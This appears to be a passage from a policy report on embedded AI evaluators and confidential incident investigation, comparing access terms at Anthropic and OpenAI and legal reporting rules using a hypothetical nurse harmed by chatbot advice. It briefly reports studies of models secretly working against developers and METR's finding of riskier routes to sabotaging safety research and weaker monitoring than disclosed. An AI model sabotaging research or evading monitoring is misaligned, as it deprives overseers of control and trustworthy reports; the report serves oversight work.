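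Six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions within categories it defined in advance, and that it decides what belongs in them.

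That access apparently stops short of users' conversations. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists three kinds of information that Anthropic withholds: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and model architecture. "Customers" most naturally includes someone who asks Claude about tablets, though it could in theory mean only businesses.

Anthropic has let outsiders study user conversations in a separate pilot. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each worked with a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The samples came from individual users' accounts and excluded business customers. The researchers never received raw transcripts, and only aggregate findings came out. The pilot is the nearest AI precedent for the researcher level, though it is stricter.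 Its form of access suits questions such as how often people ask about medicines, but researchers who can't read a conversation would have trouble explaining what went wrong in it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
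| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with many transcripts from training and test runs | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

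Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one of Apollo's better terms, which bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the "employee-level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

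None of these published terms mentions ordinary users' conversations. Some user text might still reach the assessors, since OpenAI lists training data among the resources it shares and trains on some users' chats. But nobody has asked any of the four to investigate a case like the nurse's. The outsiders with the deepest access to AI companies study what models do in training, in tests and when the companies' own staff use them, and can't see what a model told a patient.

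The agreements are more useful as a guide to running confidential access. At Anthropic, a contract binds a small named team from METR, and the rest of METR's staff have no access to its work. At OpenAI, under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disputes over access or redactions go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An incident investigator would need the same freedom to report a refusal, but its appeals would need to go to somebody outside the company.

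These terms are private arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators.

### The nurse's case under each set of rules

Under current law, probably nobody outside the provider would ever read the nurse's conversation unless she showed it to them.

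| Rules | Is a report owed? | Who receives the transcript? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | No, because an ordinary chatbot isn't a device | Nobody | Nothing |
| GDPR breach notification | No, because bad advice isn't a data breach | Nobody | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the chatbot isn't high-risk | Nobody | Nothing, unless an authority issues a warning anyway |
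| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Possibly, if it runs on one of the largest models and the provider signed the Code | Perhaps the AI Office, in full or in summary | Nothing that the law guarantees |
| California SB 53 | No, because one hospital stay fits none of its four categories | Nobody | Nothing, even in the annual totals |
| Graded access | Yes, if a hospital stay is enough to require a report | The investigator; researchers get a redacted version | The product, the fault, the dates and what to do |

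Small differences in the facts can have an odd effect on whether an incident is reported and disclosed. If an app sold to manage her medicines had given the same advice, it could have led to an FDA report and a redacted account in a public database.

If someone stole a user's transcript, European law would probably require the provider to notify the data protection authority, and to tell the user too if the theft put her at high risk. That notice would only have to cover the theft. If the transcript contained dangerous advice, the law might well not require the company to tell her so.

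### Objections to confidential access

Governments can fail to protect sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that attackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A central store holding the conversations of everyone a chatbot had harmed would be an obvious target, and the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned of attacks on the reporting infrastructure itself. Attackers also target specialist evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

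The best protection is to avoid building a separate store of conversations. The provider already holds the conversation, so an investigator can read it on the provider's equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic with other material. The sealed copy can stay there too, encrypted, while the incident body holds the key and a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the text but would expose any later change to it. For evidence that has to leave the provider's equipment, METR (2026) describes suitable controls: researchers can open transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and software monitors the access logs for unusual activity. None of this stops a dishonest investigator from repeating what they read, so breaking confidence has to carry a penalty.

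A more serious complaint is that confidentiality mostly benefits companies, and METR's experience supports it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, a reason that has nothing to do with users. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers had to take much of the rest on trust.

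An earlier METR review, from October, shows what redaction can hide. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was low, and METR agreed. But after reading withheld examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded, METR judged that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker, as 春夏冬 recounts. It recommended publishing four of the withheld items. The confidential reader caught the problem, which is an argument for having one, but the public version had still given too reassuring an impression.

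Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given them. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

Gyges is right about revocable access, which is a reason to put an incident investigator's access into law. Cotra's objection is harder to answer, though publishing an invented conversation that reproduces the failure would partly do so. When no invented conversation reproduces it, the public will have to trust somebody, and it should at least know how many passages the provider cut and why.

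Confidential access doesn't solve the problem of small groups either. If a public entry covers only three people, their colleagues may recognise one of them. The incident body can publish the product and the fault at once but hold back the description of the people until more cases arrive. This delay does little harm, because adults on long-term medicines should check with a pharmacist however many people the fault has hurt. The body also has to avoid frequent small updates. If a total rises from 11 to 12 in the week the nurse was in hospital, her neighbours can guess who the twelfth person is.

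A warning issued only after a full review could come too late. Suppose 200 users a week receive the same bad advice and 2% of them end up in hospital. About 52 people would be hospitalized before a warning that followed a three-month review, compared with about two before a warning issued after three days. So the warning and the explanation need separate deadlines. Both could follow aviation's timetable: a report within 72 hours, with a short public alert if the danger looks real, then early findings after 30 days and a full account after three months. Some early alerts will be wrong, and the body will have to withdraw them publicly. False alarms are acceptable when the advice is as harmless as "ask a pharmacist first".

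The objection with the least evidence for or against it is that users will stop confiding in chatbots. The survey by Tran and colleagues doesn't settle it, because none of its scenarios involved an investigation after an injury. Investigations would add little exposure compared with the reading that OpenAI's contractors already do. A provider could test the objection by telling some randomly chosen users that an investigator may read a conversation after serious harm, then comparing how many people in each group ask about their health. A large difference would make the case for investigating only the most serious incidents much stronger.

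### Who should do the redacting

Somebody has to turn the full log into the versions that researchers and the public see, and whoever does this controls what those readers can learn about the incident.

**The provider** is the easiest choice because it knows how its logs work and nobody new has to read the conversation. But it also has the most to lose from an honest account. It could delete the length of the nurse's treatment from the record, citing her privacy, and so remove the proof that the advice was wrong.

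**The regulator**, the FDA, redacts American medical device reports before publishing them. A regulator has legal powers and no product to defend, but it may have its own failures to hide, such as a warning it ignored. Users may also hesitate to let an agency with enforcement powers handle their conversations, much as pilots would rather report safety problems to NASA than to the FAA, which can penalize them.

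**An independent body** fits the aviation precedent best. NASA can't punish pilots and doesn't sell aircraft, so it has little reason to remove too much or too little from a report. The weak points are money and staff. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work itself because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. An incident body that depended on the companies it investigated would soon face the criticism that Gyges makes of METR. A mandatory levy on all large providers, collected by a regulator, would be safer.

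Dividing the work is probably better than giving it all to one party. The provider would mask names, phone numbers and account details, and label each redaction with its reason, much as the FDA marks trade secrets and private details with different codes. The independent body would compare the result with the full log, restore anything readers need to understand the incident, and remove what the provider's software missed. The nurse would see the draft, because she knows better than any editor which details her colleagues would recognise. The regulator would enforce the deadlines, and a court would hear appeals.

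Privacy and commercial secrecy should be treated separately throughout. The nurse should have the main say over cuts that protect her. The provider can propose cuts that protect its trade secrets, but the independent body should decide whether to make them. Anthropic's agreement with METR is weakest on this last point.

If thousands of reports arrive, the body won't be able to check each one, but it can check a random sample. If a provider has cut too much from 5% of its records, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those records, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. For deaths and disputed cases, someone independent should read every record in full.
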